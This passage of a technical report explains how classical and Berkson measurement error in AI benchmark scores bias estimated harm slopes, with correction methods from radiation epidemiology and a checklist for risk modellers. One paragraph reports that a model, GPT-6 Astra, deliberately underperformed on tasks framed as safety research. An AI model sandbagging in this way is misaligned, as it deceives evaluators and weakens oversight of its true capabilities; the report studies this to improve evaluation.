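Neither correction is sure to make the slope estimate from a small study more accurate. In Nab and Groenwold's simulations with 125 people, the uncorrected slope had a mean squared error of 0.015, compared with 0.019 for SIMEX and 0.026 for regression calibration. Many AI comparisons have far fewer than 125 systems, so a corrected slope may be right on average but further from the truth than the uncorrected slope in any one study.

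### Models that treat capability as unknown

A Bayesian model can estimate each system's true capability and the harm slope together. Skarstein, Martino and Muff (2023), in *A joint Bayesian framework for missing data and measurement error*, describe a version that allows for both types of error. In the notation used here, it combines four statements:

- harm depends on true capability X;
- X = L + V, which adds Berkson error;
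- W = L + U, which adds classical error;
- the shared part L has some distribution across systems, which may depend on other variables such as release date.

The analyst supplies the harm data, the scores and a prior for each unknown quantity. The priors for the error variances need to be based on repeated tests, validation data or expert knowledge, because the harm data and scores usually can't determine these variances. The analysis produces a range of plausible values for the harm slope and for each system's true capability. The harm data also inform the capability estimates, so a system that causes unexpectedly high harm gets a somewhat higher capability estimate than it would from its score alone.

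If the only error is Berkson error, the model doesn't need a distribution for L, because the analyst knows the assigned levels. The framework also treats a missing score as a score with infinite error. This could be useful for AI because developers rarely test every system on every benchmark. However, it assumes that whether a score is missing doesn't depend on the score itself, and a developer that publishes only its good results would violate this assumption.

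Dellaporta and Damoulas propose a Bayesian method that doesn't require repeated tests or a known error variance and allows the analyst's assumptions about the error to be partly wrong. But the analyst still has to choose between a classical and a Berkson setup.

### The cost of the wrong correction

Dividing a slope by λ makes it less accurate if the error was Berkson. The table applies the same correction, with λ = 0.8, to the invented examples. The figures in brackets are the implied rise in damage over 40 points. The true rise is 100-fold.

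| Error in the data | Slope without correction | Slope after dividing by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.04 (40-fold) | 0.05 (100-fold) |
| Berkson | 0.05 (100-fold) | 0.0625 (316-fold) |
| Both | 0.04 (40-fold) | 0.05 (100-fold) |

An analyst who corrects for Berkson error as if it were classical overstates the rise in damage by a factor of 3.2, which is a larger mistake than leaving classical error uncorrected.

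Over-correction can also happen when some of the error is classical. An analyst with validation data might use the squared correlation between scores and true capability to estimate λ. The two are equal if all the error is classical, but Berkson scatter lowers the correlation without flattening the slope. In the mixed example, the squared correlation is 0.64, and dividing 0.04 by 0.64 gives 0.0625 again. The right divisor in both mixed and purely classical cases is the slope from regressing true capability on the score, which is 0.8 in this example.

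### Corrections for both errors in radiation studies

Researchers who study radiation and cancer have dealt with mixtures like these for decades. Rehms and colleagues corrected for both types of error in data on 34,809 German uranium miners. They calculated each miner's radon exposure from several quantities, including the concentration of radon gas, the type of work and the hours worked. Most of these quantities contained both types of error. They used a single Bayesian model to account for the errors and the miners' lung cancer deaths together.

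Without correction, the slope relating exposure to the logarithm of the death rate was 0.118 (95% interval 0.109 to 0.128). After correction, it was 0.155 (0.107 to 0.203). The uncorrected slope was about 24% lower, and its interval was a fifth as wide. Most of the corrected interval lies above the uncorrected one, so someone who relied on the uncorrected interval would have been far too confident.

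Rehms and colleagues also tested the method on simulated groups of 5,000 miners. With a true slope of 0.3, the uncorrected estimates were 27% too low on average, and the corrected ones were 1.4% too high. Assuming the wrong shape for the exposure distributions made little difference. But they didn't test the effect of mistaking one type of error for the other, which is the more likely problem in an AI harm model.

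Corrected estimates can depend heavily on the correction method. Kwon, Hoffman and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian dose-response analysis for epidemiological studies with complex uncertainty in dose estimation*, describe a study of thyroid tumours in people exposed to fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada. When the researchers treated all the error as Berkson, the excess relative risk per unit of dose was 11.4. Allowing for a mixture of errors raised it to 23.1 with one method and 63.8 with another. In a study of thyroid cancer after the Chernobyl accident, a correction for large classical errors raised the estimate from 48.7 to 138, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 500 million. With an interval that wide, the data provide almost no information about the size of the risk after the correction.

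### Errors shared by many systems

Some errors in radiation studies affect many people at once. If researchers misjudge how much fallout landed on a village, they will misjudge the doses of everyone who lived there. Adding more villagers to the study won't average out this error.

A benchmark flaw can affect AI systems in the same way. A flaw that shrinks all the gaps between scores by a fifth, like a milder form of the one in the airline benchmark, makes the harm slope 1.25 times as steep as it should be, however many systems the analyst has. Repeated tests on the same benchmark can't detect the flaw, because it affects every run.

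Errors can also be shared within groups. Suppose an analyst has 20 systems from each of five developers. Each developer's testing software shifts the scores of all its systems by a random amount with an SD of 4 points, and each system also has its own error with an SD of 5. The average error across all 100 systems has a variance of

16/5 + 25/100 = 3.45.

Doubling the number of systems from each developer reduces this only to 3.33. For the shared error, the sample size is five.

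Kwon and colleagues use a simulation with two loops to keep shared and individual errors separate. The outer loop draws a value for each shared quantity, such as the amount of fallout on a village, and the inner loop draws the errors specific to each person. Each pass produces one possible set of true doses for everyone in the study. They generated 5,000 sets for 2,376 people who lived near a Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan, and gave more weight to sets that better fitted the pattern of disease.

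In tests with simulated disease, this method and ordinary regression gave similar results when the dose errors were small. When the errors were large and many were shared, this method had much less bias than ordinary regression, and its intervals contained the true slope much more often. An AI version would draw one possible benchmark flaw, apply it to every system's score, and then add an independent error for each system.

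No correction method is best for every mixture of errors. Wu and colleagues warn that regression calibration and SIMEX can correct too little when shared errors are large, while averaging over many sets of doses can correct too much when shared errors are small. They also cite a study of thyroid nodules in Kazakhstan in which the averaging method reduced the slope for external radiation from 4.16 to 1.47 but raised the slope for internal radiation from 0.88 to 3.59. An analyst therefore can't assume that a correction will make a slope steeper.

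### Errors that are neither classical nor Berkson

Keogh and White use a more general equation for errors that depend on the true value. In the notation used here, it is

W = ψ + θX + U,

where ψ is a constant shift and θ shows how much the score rises for each point of true capability. Classical error has ψ = 0 and θ = 1. Repeated tests can't estimate either value, because both affect every test in the same way.

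Weak elicitation, meaning that evaluators fail to get a system's best performance, can make θ less than 1. If the strongest systems need the best prompts and software to perform at their best, their scores will fall furthest below their true capability. Suppose θ is 0.8 in the running example and the random error still has an SD of 5. The fitted slope is 0.045, which is only 10% too low, because the shrunken gaps between scores partly offset the attenuation. Repeated tests give a reliability of 0.72, and the standard correction raises the slope to 0.0625. This estimate is 25% too high, worse than the uncorrected one, because the correction removes the attenuation but not the effect of the shrunken gaps.

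How training on test questions affects the harm slope depends on which systems it helps. If weaker developers are more likely to train on the questions, the scores are too close together and the slope tends to be too steep. If the leading systems benefit most, the slope tends to be too flat. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* adds that influential developers can distort comparisons by reporting only some of their results. Testing systems on questions written after their training ended can help measure the effect of leaked questions, but it won't correct for missing results.

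A benchmark can also become too easy to measure the best systems. According to Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 100% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. On the harder ExploitGym, they scored 42.4% and 30.3%. If Astra scored 100% every time, an analyst estimating error from repeated ExploitBench tests would find none, although Astra's true capability could be anywhere above the top of the scale. The analyst should treat such a score as a lower bound or use the harder benchmark. Wrongly marked answers can create a similar ceiling below 100%.

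Systems might also underperform deliberately. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, reports that Astra completed about 10% of graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research and about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. A system that underperforms in every run will look consistent, so repeated runs would underestimate the error. Evaluators can instead vary how they present a task and compare the results with what the system does for ordinary users.

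### Sensitivity analysis with only a few systems

Analysts who can't estimate the error well can still show how much it would matter. Nab and Groenwold did this with the kidney data, using only one blood pressure reading per woman. They assumed the error variance was most likely 48 but could be anywhere from 37 to 59, and drew many values from that range. Regression calibration then gave slopes from 1.75 to 2.38, all well above the original 1.18. SIMEX gave slopes from 1.43 to 1.88 with no clear pattern, because simulation noise hid the effect of changing the error variance.

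The same approach can cover uncertainty about the type of error. Suppose an analyst has tested eight AI systems and found a harm slope of 0.04. If all the error is Berkson, the right divisor is 1. If some or all of it is classical, the divisor is lower.

| Assumed divisor | Harm slope | Rise in damage over 40 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (Berkson error only) | 0.040 | 40-fold |
| 0.9 | 0.044 | 60-fold |
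| 0.8 | 0.050 | 100-fold |
| 0.7 | 0.057 | 193-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.067 | 464-fold |

It can be more useful to work backwards from a decision. If a developer would need stronger safeguards for a rise of more than 200-fold, the divisor would have to be below about 0.7, so the analyst can ask whether the benchmark is likely to be that unreliable. The number of tasks sets a minimum for the error variance, and repeated tests of other systems on the same benchmark can give a better estimate. Keogh and White also recommend trying different values for errors that repeated tests can't detect, such as θ.

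The table leaves out the sampling uncertainty from having only eight systems. Nab and Groenwold suggest drawing a random value for each corrected slope, based on its standard error, and plotting the results together. With eight systems, the range will probably be very wide, and measurement error may not be the main reason.

### A checklist for risk modellers

1. Decide what the slope is for. Leave it uncorrected if its only use is to predict harm from the same test for more systems from the same population.
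2. List each step that produced the capability figure. For each one, note whether the true capability or the recorded level came first.
3. Look for errors that don't average zero, such as weak elicitation, leaked questions, score ceilings and deliberate underperformance. Fix these with better tests where possible, because dividing by λ won't remove them.
4. Check whether the recorded level could affect harm directly, for example by triggering safeguards or attracting attackers. Regression calibration can't handle this.
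5. Test some systems again with new tasks to estimate the classical error variance. If the harm model covers different systems, keep the variance and recalculate λ.
6. Compare the recorded levels with a more realistic test for as many systems as the budget allows, especially if the levels are assigned and harm is curved.
7. Match the correction to the error. A straight-line slope with pure Berkson error needs none. Use regression calibration for classical error in a straight-line model, SIMEX or a Bayesian model for curved harm, and a Bayesian model for large shared errors.
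8. Include the uncertainty in λ when calculating intervals, and count the groups that share an error as well as the individual systems.
9. Publish the slope with and without correction, and the range of results under other plausible assumptions. Cooper and colleagues recommend also stating the type of error, how likely it is to cause bias, and the direction and size of that bias if known.
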